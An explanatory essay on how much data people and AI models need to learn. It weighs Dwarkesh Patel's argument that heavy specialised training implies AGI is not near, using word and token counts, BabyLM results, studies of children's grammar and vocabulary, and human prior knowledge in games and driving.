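# How much data people and AI models need to learn, and whether human-like learners would still need specialised training

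## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

In machine learning, sample efficiency means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People appear to be far more sample-efficient than AI models. Most people start using an unfamiliar program at work with almost no preparation, whereas AI companies train their models for office work on large numbers of practice tasks built for particular tools and occupations. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about whether this contrast shows that AI is still far from doing whole jobs.

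A new employee opens an expense-reporting program that she has never seen, with receipts from a trip, a two-page guide and a colleague at the next desk. She guesses that the plus sign starts a new report. The program rejects her hotel bill, her colleague tells her to enter the tax on a separate line, and she files the report before lunch. A month later she files another without help. Given the same receipts and guide, an AI agent (a language model that can read a computer's screen and issue clicks and keystrokes) may well file the report too. But to judge how well it learns, a manager would also need to know how much its developer had it practise on similar programs beforehand, how many mistakes it made while filing the report, and whether next month it will be able to use what it found out about hotel tax.

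### What a figure for sample efficiency means

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, writes sample efficiency as a fraction:

sample efficiency = 1 / (number of samples the learner needs to reach a given score on a given task)

A learner that needs twice as many samples to reach the same performance is half as efficient. Dorner counts the data needed to reach a fixed performance rather than comparing scores after a fixed amount of data, because double the score in a video game need not mean double the skill. Calculating efficiency therefore requires choosing a task, a target score and a unit of data, since a sample could be one expense report, one click or one word of the guide.

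The choice of level can change the answer a lot. Dorner used published training curves for programs that learned a set of 57 Atari video games to estimate how quickly sample efficiency had improved. The estimated doubling time was 10 months for reaching one early program's score, and 18 months for reaching a stronger program's score on the same games. In the expense case, "can use the program" might mean filing one taxi receipt, which a learner could master quickly, or filing a month of claims in three currencies with nothing sent back by the accounts department, which could take the same learner much longer.

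Prior knowledge is everything a learner brings to a task before first practising it, whether inherited or learned. The employee has filled in web forms for years and knows what a tax is. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues against judging AI by skill alone, because a developer can get a high score on a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and neither shows much about the system's ability to learn something new. Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the test differs from the practice. On that view, a clean comparison needs two systems with similar prior knowledge and similar amounts of practice, and an office worker and a language model differ greatly in both.

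This is why published comparisons can differ so much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares the words a person meets before adulthood with the text used to train a model, and finds that the model gets close to a million times more. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), people and neural networks were given closely matched lessons in sorting images, and the networks gained as much accuracy per training image as the people did. Both results can be correct, because Patel counts what a learner takes in from the beginning, while the image experiment counts only a short course on one narrow task, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

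### How a current model gets its skills

*Learning to Play* (2026) describes neural networks as normally trained from zero knowledge, starting with random weights. The weights are the stored numbers that determine what the model does with an input, and training changes them.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and writes, and are on average somewhat shorter than a word. Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model gains broad knowledge of language and the world, including a fair amount about accounting and office software.

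Developers then train the model on expert examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The most useful examples show the work as well as the result. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* gives the example of a financial model in Excel, where a company's existing data may contain only finished spreadsheets and a recording of an expert at work adds the steps for building one.

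The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, a program checks the outcome, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the attempts that passed more likely. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the two standard checks, which are comparing the answer with the correct one in mathematics and running the program in coding. Office software takes more work because a developer has to build an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader. For the expense case, this could be a copy of the expense software, a few thousand invented trips, and a script that checks each filed report for the right totals and codes.

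RLVR usually starts from a model that has already learned from expert examples, as *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) explains, although some teams go straight from pretraining to RLVR. In the most common method, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and training compares them with one another. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare and the model's weights do not change. A model must therefore sometimes succeed before it can learn from RLVR, and learning from expert examples first is one way to get it to that point.

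RLVR also gives the model little feedback, usually just a pass or fail at the end of each attempt, with no indication of where it went wrong. The employee learned where she had gone wrong and how to fix it from her colleague's one-sentence remark about hotel tax. With only a pass or fail, that information has to be inferred from differences between many rollouts.

Once a company releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, however many people use it. One exception, reported by Inc. Russia in November 2026, is a platform from the start-up Trajectory that gathers feedback from a client's use of an openly available model and retrains the model on it. Each update is still a training run on collected data, but these runs happen more often than the big developers' releases.

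### Learning during use, and keeping it

In-context learning means using information from a session to do a task better, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a model can read a guide, try a button, see an error message and use all of this to choose its next step. It can therefore do better at the end of a session than at the start.

Continual learning is more demanding, since it means gaining lasting knowledge and skill during use without losing earlier abilities. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, compare present language models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and can follow the current conversation but forms no new lasting memories. Updating the weights with each day's experience could make new learning last, but it often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets better at the new task and worse at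 the old ones. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, still describe existing models as unable to move what they pick up in context into their long-term weights. The paper proposes an offline phase that does this transfer on a schedule. Google had not put this research into its products when Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* described it in November 2026.

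People who argue over whether models "learn like humans" are often talking about different quantities, so it helps to name them. *Efficiency during training* concerns how much data and practice go into a model before release. *Efficiency within a session* concerns how much instruction and how many attempts the model needs with an unfamiliar tool while its weights stay fixed. *Retention* is how much of the improvement remains when the same work comes up again.

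An example with invented numbers shows how easily these can diverge. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 50,000 tasks in other expense programs. The agent then files a correct report in the unfamiliar program in 40 actions, while the employee takes 60. A month later the employee needs 25 actions, but the agent needs 40 again and makes the same wrong turn at the hotel tax. Judged only on the first morning, the agent is the better learner, but it is extremely slow if the 50,000 training tasks are counted. The manager would also have to explain the hotel tax to it every month.

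Tests tend to measure one quantity at a time. The benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) places a test taker in an unfamiliar interactive environment and counts the actions it uses both to work out the rules and to reach the goal. The score for each level is the ratio of a human baseline to that count, squared, so an agent that takes 100 actions where a good human player took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. This measures efficiency within a session, but not the amount of training data behind the agent or what it might remember afterwards.

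There is also no agreed way to match the stages of a model's learning to those of a person's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that pretraining and reinforcement learning fall somewhere between human evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He placed in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning, and likened it to a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. He treated continual learning as a separate problem. If he is right, comparing a model's training directly with an employee's first week pairs stages that do not correspond, though this alone would not settle how large the remaining difference is.

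### Patel's argument of December 2025

Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in June 2025. He sharpened this criticism on 2 December in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that expecting transformative AI within a few years fits badly with enthusiasm about the growth of reinforcement learning (Patel, 2025).

Patel uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A model that did half of every accountant's tasks would not count as having automated any accounting jobs. In this argument, a human-like learner is a system that becomes competent at an unfamiliar tool or job with about as much instruction and practice as a new employee gets, and keeps what it learned. Specialised training, which Patel calls "pre-baking", is training before release on tasks or expert examples built for a particular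 tool, skill or occupation.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI companies are investing heavily in specialised training, for example in RL environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel.
2. People need no such phase. Nobody rehearses every program they might ever use before starting work, and a human-like learner would not have to either.
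3. Models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, or they will not.
4. If they will, specialised training is pointless.
5. If they will not, AGI is not imminent, because jobs depend on skills and context that workers can acquire only by doing them.
6. So either specialised training is pointless or AGI is not imminent.

Patel supports the claim about jobs with a story from a dinner. A biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel thinks the researcher missed why the biologist is valuable, which is that she can learn each new task from a few words of correction. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her next small task will be just as specific to the laboratory,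 and nobody could afford to build a separate training pipeline for each one.

The six steps yield only an either/or, so someone could accept them and conclude that AGI is near and the companies are wasting their money. To reach a forecast, Patel argues that companies would not pay to build in a consultant's skill at PowerPoint if they expected their models to pick it up unaided, so they must expect models to keep learning poorly on the job. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, draws a similar lesson from the billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts for questions and worked answers. He sees this as a modest reason to expect AGI later, since the effort implies that models still lack "the critical core of learning". Inferring a forecast from spending assumes that the spending reflects what the companies believe, and that they are right about their own models.

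### What the argument depends on

The comparison with people depends on facts about offices that Patel takes as obvious. One could measure how long employees need to become good at a new program, rather than just able to start using it, and how much of their speed comes from years of using other software.

Learning on the job is a matter of degree, and it involves two abilities, picking up a skill and retaining it. A model might master an unfamiliar tool within a session and retain none of it. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with early versions soon and a human level perhaps 5 to 10 years later. One reader commented on Patel's essay that in-context learning might come to serve as continual learning if training on varied enough environments produced agents that work out new situations as they go and keep notes for themselves.

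"Pointless" is the word in the argument most open to objection, because a company can train a skill once and copy it into millions of sessions, which could repay the cost even if the model could have learned the skill alone. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but replies that most jobs require too much company-specific skill for this to help much. Amodei questions Patel's view of what the training is for. He says Anthropic uses RL environments to give the model enough variety to generalise to tasks it never practised, as happened when pretraining moved from narrow collections of text to the wider internet, rather than to cover particular skills one by one. Specialised training would then help models become able to learn on the job, rather than replace that learning.

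Amodei also doubts that AGI requires continual learning. He expects broad knowledge and in-context learning to supply most of what AGI needs, and cites programming, where a model can read an entire codebase into its context instead of spending six months learning it. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have.

Models that learn inefficiently might still become good enough at AI research to discover a better way to learn. If so, their failure to learn on the job today would be weak evidence of how near AGI is. Patel calls such a discovery "super implausible" because people have worked on the problem for the better part of a century, and the automated researchers would have to solve it while lacking learning abilities that children have.

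## Counting the data each learner has had

### Words against tokens

Patel's estimate that a model takes in close to a million times more language than a person is easy to redo by hand. He supposes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that gives, between birth and the age of 18,

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

An essay on the forum LessWrong lists the training set sizes of several openly available models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Dividing these by 210 million gives ratios from about 70,000 to 190,000. A ratio of a million would require about 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest training set on that list. Patel assumes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so his ratio of a million comes from the upper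 part of that range. Some closed models may have been trained on that much data, but their developers mostly don't publish the figure.

The division also mixes words with tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, a common rule of thumb for English, the ratios fall to between 55,000 and 150,000.

Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour is on the high side, at least for small children. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper bound on what a child hears by the age of three, and Patel's rate gives 35 million. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five, and Patel's rate gives 58 million. Researchers who train models on child-sized amounts of text usually allow 100 million words by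 the age of 12 or 13, while Patel's rate gives 140 to 150 million. Even 100 million is generous, because extrapolating from recordings of children under four gives only tens of millions by the age of 12.

The ratio is larger for a child who has heard fewer words. At 100 million words it is 150,000 to 400,000. Patel's ratio of a million fits a five-year-old quite well, with 30 million words heard against 30 trillion tokens for the model. Anyone quoting a ratio should therefore give the person's age. But no reasonable choice of figures brings the ratio below the tens of thousands, so it is safe to conclude that models take in vastly more language than people do.

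It is less clear that models need this much data, so the ratio is not yet a measure of sample efficiency. The 18-year-old speaks one or two languages and knows no pharmacology, whereas the model also learned pharmacology, contract law, dozens of languages and a great deal of computer code from its trillions of tokens. Developers have also had little reason to use less data because, as noted in the LessWrong essay, internet text has been so plentiful that adding new pages usually cost less than getting more out of the old ones. However, the ratio counts only pretraining data and omits all the expert examples and rollouts that came afterwards.

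### Adding the senses

The LessWrong essay argues that a fair count should include what children see, hear and touch, because they do not learn from words alone. By the time someone points at a striped animal and says "zebra", a child has spent years learning to tell objects, animals and people apart, so she only has to connect the word to something she can already pick out. A model trained purely on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words used around "zebra".

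Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made a well-known estimate of the visual part in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes a second each, over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake in her first four years:

2 million × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 million gigabytes

He compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 20,000 gigabytes. By this count, the four-year-old has had 57 times as much data, and at the same rate a 12-year-old would have had about 170 times as much.

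The LessWrong essay corrects several of these inputs. In 2006, Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits a second for each of its million fibres, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes see largely the same scene, so the essay multiplies one eye's output by 1.2 rather than 2. It allows 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, and raises the number of tokens from 10 trillion to 40 trillion. It counts about 4 bits of information in each token instead of the 16 bits needed to store it, because much of any text is predictable from what comes before.

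Child: 10 million bits × 1.2 × 200 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Model: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

By this count, the child has had about 15 times as much data as the model. Counting the text at its full storage size lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1.

So the model has had 100,000 times as much data as the child if one counts words, but the child has had 15 times as much as the model if one counts bits. The second figure is much less reliable. The essay removes the predictable part of the text but not of what the child sees, such as the same kitchen on a thousand mornings, and this overstates the child's data relative to the model's. As Byrnes objects, it also leaves out the pictures and video that many current models train on. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is between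 26 and 264 tokens for each waking second. Converting the retina's output at the essay's 4 bits per token would give 2.5 million tokens a second. There is no agreed way to convert vision into tokens, and who has had more data depends almost entirely on that conversion.

Byrnes and Patel both reply, without relying on the arithmetic, that people blind from birth, and people both deaf and blind, are generally about as intelligent and competent as everyone else, apart from tasks that need the missing sense. Yang and colleagues also note that blind children acquire language without any visual input. If people can go without most of the usual sensory data and still have normal general intelligence, the amount of that data cannot be what makes people learn quickly. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and reach the same level.

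The strength of this reply depends on how much of the sensory stream is vision. Byrnes puts it at more than 99%, but warns that he had not checked the figure and that the method of calculating it is disputed. On that estimate, a blind 12-year-old has received perhaps a seventh as much information as the model's text contains, which removes the child's supposed lead. The LessWrong essay suggests instead that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are might together match vision. In that case the blind child would still be well ahead, but she would have lost half of the total without any harm to her intelligence. The reply shows that sight is unnecessary for general intelligence, so LeCun's figure does not explain human learning. It leaves open whether a person could manage on words alone, since even a deafblind child handles objects, moves about and finds out what happens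 when she lets go of a cup.

### Giving models a child's ration of words

Researchers can train a model on as many words as a child hears and see what it learns. The BabyLM challenge has invited them to do this every year since 2023, with a limit of 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. The organisers supply a collection of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources for the current edition. The 100 million words include 28.4 million from transcripts of conversations with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from the simplified English edition of Wikipedia.

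The usual grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores between 74% and 78% for four models trained on 100 million words. On EWoK, which uses a similar comparison to test whether a model can tell a plausible situation from an implausible one, the same models score between 52% and 55%, hardly better than guessing. They also score close to chance on keeping track of changes to the things a text describes, getting 16% to 22% where guessing would get 20%.

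A model trained on a hundred million words of text evidently learns a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about how the world works. A 12-year-old who has had the same number of words knows that a dropped glass may break. She may have learned this by watching and handling glasses, which would support counting sensory data as well as words. So far, adding pictures has not helped the models much. The organisers offered a version of the data with 2.9 million captioned images, and Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the track for text and images did better than the organisers' own baseline models. This is evidence against the idea that present methods only lack images, though captioned images provide much less than a child gets from watching and handling things.

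"Human scale" also understates how much these models read, because they go through their text repeatedly. Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words, nearly five times what Patel's adult has met by 18. According to the LessWrong essay, reading a text up to four times can help a model almost as much as reading four times as much new text. The first two editions of the contest set no limit on repetition, because the organisers reasoned that people can return to their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, object that the organisers gave no justification for this assumption about how children learn. The organisers have since capped training at ten passes, because they found that entries with more computing power scored higher and they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

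The best entries also don't always learn from the kind of language a child hears. Entrants may swap in their own text, and only about 10% of the 2024 winner's training data was speech from conversations with children. In 2025 the contest ranked performance on language tasks separately from resemblance to people. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) identifies the winner on language tasks with 10 million words as a model called AMLM hard decay. By Bazin and colleagues' count, that model's training data included no speech from conversations with children. They conclude that even with these advantages, models trained on child-sized data generally do worse than people on tests of syntax.

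### Where children pull ahead in grammar

An average over many grammar tests can hide the most important cases, so Yang and colleagues chose four specific constructions. Linguists have long debated these because children master them while almost never hearing a sentence that would settle the rule. One is binding, which governs what words such as "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to refer to the girl, and "himself" would be wrong even though the sentence mentions a boy earlier. Sentences that would make this rule clear to a learner make up about 0.07% of the training data. Another construction is the yes/no question. To turn "The boy who is tired can sleep" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", which belongs to the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. The researchers also tested islands, which are parts of a sentence that a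 question word cannot be moved out of, as in the unacceptable "What did she laugh after he dropped?"

They trained small GPT-2-style models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range for a child of three to five, and on 100 million words to represent early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the smaller sets was transcribed speech. They also made versions of these sets without the sentences that directly reveal the rules for questions and binding. The tests covered nine kinds of item, with 500 sentence pairs for each, and the scores are averages over three training runs. The table shows scores for models trained without the revealing sentences at 10 to 50 million words, and with them at 100 million, beside results from earlier studies of children.

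| Construction | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ("herself") | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 58% (age 4 to 4½) | 89% (age 6 to 6½) |
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 38% (about 3 to 4½) | 80% (about 4½ to 6) |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% | 55% to 67% (about 3 to 4) | 78% to 93% (about 4 to 5) |

With only 10 million words and no sentences that directly reveal the rules, the models score above chance on every construction. Many linguists have held that a learner could not do this without inborn knowledge of grammar. But the models and children improve differently. Four-year-olds do little better than the models on binding, but by six they are right nine times out of ten. On yes/no questions, children improve sharply, while the models' scores move closer to chance as they get more text.

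Yang and colleagues describe the models as levelling off near 75% on binding, but their scores are still rising at 100 million words. Better evidence comes from the original GPT-2, which has the same design and scores only 77.5% after training on 40 gigabytes of text, or something like seven billion words. At Patel's rate, a six-year-old has heard about 70 million words, so a hundred times a child's data has not been enough for this design to match her on this construction. A hundred is far less than a million, but this figure compares learners on the same rule.

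The comparison is still rough. The children acted out sentences with toys or produced their own, while the models compared the probabilities of two written sentences, and Yang and colleagues warn against treating the difference between the scores as exact. GPT-2 also learned mostly from written text, which differs from what children hear. The limit applies to small models of an old design. GPT-5.4, a far larger commercial model with much more training, scored over 90% on all nine kinds of item. The experiment shows that the small, older models learn these rules slowly from child-sized data, but leaves open whether another design would learn them faster.

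Yang and colleagues first trained one set of models on artificial strings of matching brackets, to give them a head start in handling nested structure. They built information about sentence structure into a second set, and made a third focus on nearby words at first, to imitate a young child's limited memory. Several of these changes raised scores on broad grammar tests, but none consistently closed the gap on the four constructions.

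Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, first trained models on piano music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or simple rule-driven patterns, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens, including the non-language ones, to become equally good at predicting text. But the gain did not carry over reliably to tests of grammar and knowledge, and starting with ordinary English Wikipedia worked better than starting with any of the substitutes. Saving 40% of the tokens would be valuable to a developer, but it is very small compared with a hundredfold gap, let alone a 100,000-fold one.

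### What one household provides

Children may do better than models because the talk around them suits a learner better than the text models are trained on. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) tested this in *Baby Scale*, using transcripts of recordings made at home from the child's point of view, with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on the transcripts of each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million.

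Small GPT-2 models trained on transcripts from single families averaged 55% on a grammar test of sentence pairs written in simple vocabulary. The model trained on the largest single-family set of transcripts reached 58%, and the one trained on all 20 families reached 67%. All the models scored at chance on world knowledge. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families differed by several points, and the better ones tended to have transcripts with more varied sentence patterns and more exchanges between child and caregiver. The kind of talk therefore matters as well as the amount, for both models and children.

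The experiment does not show what a model could learn from everything a child hears. All 20 families together supplied less than a tenth of the 35 million words that a single three-year-old would have heard at Patel's rate, and transcripts omit the tone of voice, the pointing and the object in the caregiver's hand. When Feng and colleagues switched to dialogues that GPT-4 wrote in the style of talk with children, and increased the amount to 200 million words, scores rose on all four of their tests, including the one for world knowledge. The invented dialogues may cover more subjects than family life does. If so, real household talk is not especially rich training text for a model, and children must be getting something from the talk, or from what surrounds it, that the models do not get.

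### Children speed up and small models do not

Frank's August 2026 study offers one account of what that might be. In all the ratios so far, every word a person has heard counts equally, whether she heard it at age one or seventeen. But a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a few years later she can hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

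Frank used vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months had filled in on at least three occasions, in American English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, whether a child says a given word depends on her ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows with age:

ability = starting efficiency + κ × log(age ÷ reference age) + a constant

If κ (the Greek letter kappa) is 1, every hour of hearing language adds the same amount of evidence, and a child who is 10% older has 10% higher odds of saying a given word. If κ is above 1, later hours count for more. Frank's estimates range from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Even at 10.6, being 10% older multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

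He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. For these models, κ was around 1. It was also around 1 when he trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, starting at half a million words. The same word-by-word calculation gave high values for the children, so the method doesn't explain the difference. Each extra portion of data removed a constant share of the models' remaining error, while the children learned more and more from each portion.

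Frank suggests that children speed up because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they learn how to learn, using words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. He doubts that simpler input at the start is a cause, since parents do not usually tune their speech closely to a child's level, and training models on easy text first does not make them learn better. But his evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports of which words their children *say*, so some of the acceleration must come from toddlers getting better at talking. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that changed what children heard.

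If the finding holds, a single ratio misdescribes the difference. Most of the words a person takes in would go towards becoming a fast learner, and each later item would take little data to learn, roughly as Patel's biologist showed with her few words of correction. However, the children Frank describes were at most three years old, so applying the finding to an adult in an office is an extrapolation.

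The comparison also stops early for the model, at 24 million words. Large commercial models can often pick up a new notation from a single example, which looks as if their learning has sped up. But Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on far more text than any child receives, and Choshen and colleagues report that models trained on BabyLM's 10 or 100 million words have trouble acquiring it.

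## Correcting for what each learner brings

Comparing only word and token counts ignores what each learner starts with. A person who picks up a new skill in an afternoon has already spent decades seeing, moving and talking. She also has a genome shaped by evolution, and a brain with perhaps twenty times as many connections as a large language model has weights. The LessWrong essay argues that correcting for such advantages removes most of the gap in sample efficiency. In a reply to the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, disputes several of its corrections. Most of the corrections can be roughly quantified.

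### Earlier experience

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured the value of earlier experience by making parts of it unusable. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without touching the spikes or a monster. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. The researchers then created different versions of the game, keeping the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

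| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| The arrow keys work in reverse | about 3 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | about 3 minutes |
| Climbing a ladder takes an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background patterns hide which surfaces hold the player up | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of a danger | 6.1 minutes |
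| Background patterns as above, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes |

The most valuable knowledge was very general. Knowing that keys open doors helped, but players lost more time when they couldn't tell which objects stood out and might be worth visiting. With every visual cue hidden, they died 40 times on average instead of three and wandered almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

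By this measure, familiar visual cues make people about 11 times faster. Their earlier experience as a whole must speed them up even more, because players of even the hardest version knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to play the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

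The same paper includes a direct comparison between people and a learning program on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, while the program, which started with no knowledge, took about 4 million. After the researchers redrew the game without its familiar cues, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell from about 1,300 to about 600. If people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, the ratio would be about 120, though the two games differ too much for that figure to be more than a guide.

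To test whether the redrawn games were harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran the program on versions of the small game with different cues hidden. The program's speed hardly changed, except that it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. Most of the human slowdown therefore came from losing the use of earlier knowledge.

Earlier knowledge can also mislead. In another game, the researchers hid rewards in empty parts of the screen and drew a princess at one end. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as people did.

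A machine that starts with the right knowledge might learn as fast as a person. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed to a program that learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do, after its designers had built in the ideas of objects, physics, agents and goals. Another reader objected that the program was not a deep learning system. The difference matters because the designers wrote the knowledge in by hand, whereas a neural network would have to learn it from data.

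### Learning to drive and to operate a robot

The best-known example of fast human learning is the teenager who can drive after about 20 hours of practice. The LessWrong essay objects that she has had nearly two decades of general preparation. Patel anticipates this objection and claims that, even counting her 16 years of physical experience, she has had at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

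This claim can be checked roughly. At 16 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. According to the essay, Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with the company's supervised system. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

| Fleet | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
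|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 330,000 times as much | about 70 times as much |
| Tesla | about 17 million times as much | about 3,600 times as much |

Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's road miles, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither fleet total shows how much data the companies needed. Cars keep adding miles after they have learned most of what they can from driving them, and a driverless taxi has to be much safer than a teenager who has just passed her test. Counting a driver's childhood experience as training data shrinks the gap enormously, and the remaining gap is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

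Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole training set is unfair, but he argues that no known algorithm would match a person even in a fair comparison. Suppose a company let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gave it 30 hours in a real car with a little instruction. If any known algorithm could then drive as well as a person, he reasons, somebody would have used it instead of taking the far harder route that Waymo and Tesla took.

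The essay's author agrees that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but doubts that the route Byrnes describes would be easier. A network with enough capacity might not fit in a car, since Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion weights. The author gives a 60% chance that a far larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years without a break, it is about 17,500 hours, which is less time than the teenager has been awake in her life but almost 600 times her driving practice.

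This is a guess about an experiment nobody has run, and Byrnes's argument also rests partly on the lack of that experiment. Still, his version of the challenge is better because the machine can have the equivalent of a childhood's experience before it has to learn quickly. Earlier experience explains why the teenager needs only 30 hours, but it doesn't provide a method for getting a machine to the same point.

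Patel's other example is robotics. He argues that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended work with one. But the operator already knows how to pick up a cup and where it should go. She only has to learn how the controls move the arm. This is a little like playing with reversed arrow keys, which slowed players by about a minute. She learns quickly mostly because of transfer, the effect of having learned one task on the speed of learning another. The example is more useful for showing what robots lack. If a person can do useful work through a robot, its hands and cameras are good enough for that work, and what is missing is the skill to control them.

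### What evolution could have supplied

Some people would count evolution, as well as childhood, as a person's pretraining. On this view, a model's trillions of tokens make up for what human ancestors learned over hundreds of millions of years.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold that much learning. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, with only 1% to 2% of it coding for proteins, against terabytes for a frontier model. The genome is in fact smaller still. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it can store 2 bits per pair:

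3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's rough figure for frontier models, takes up 10 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight, about 13,000 times the size of the human genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even if the genome did nothing but specify those connections, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them, so it cannot set them individually the way training sets a model's weights.

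A short set of instructions can still produce a useful structure. The LessWrong essay reports that training a language model first on simple rule-driven patterns, like those Veitsman and colleagues tried, made it learn from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Code for such patterns takes up almost no space, so a genome could in principle hold something similar. But a gain of this size would barely narrow the gap between how much data people and models need.

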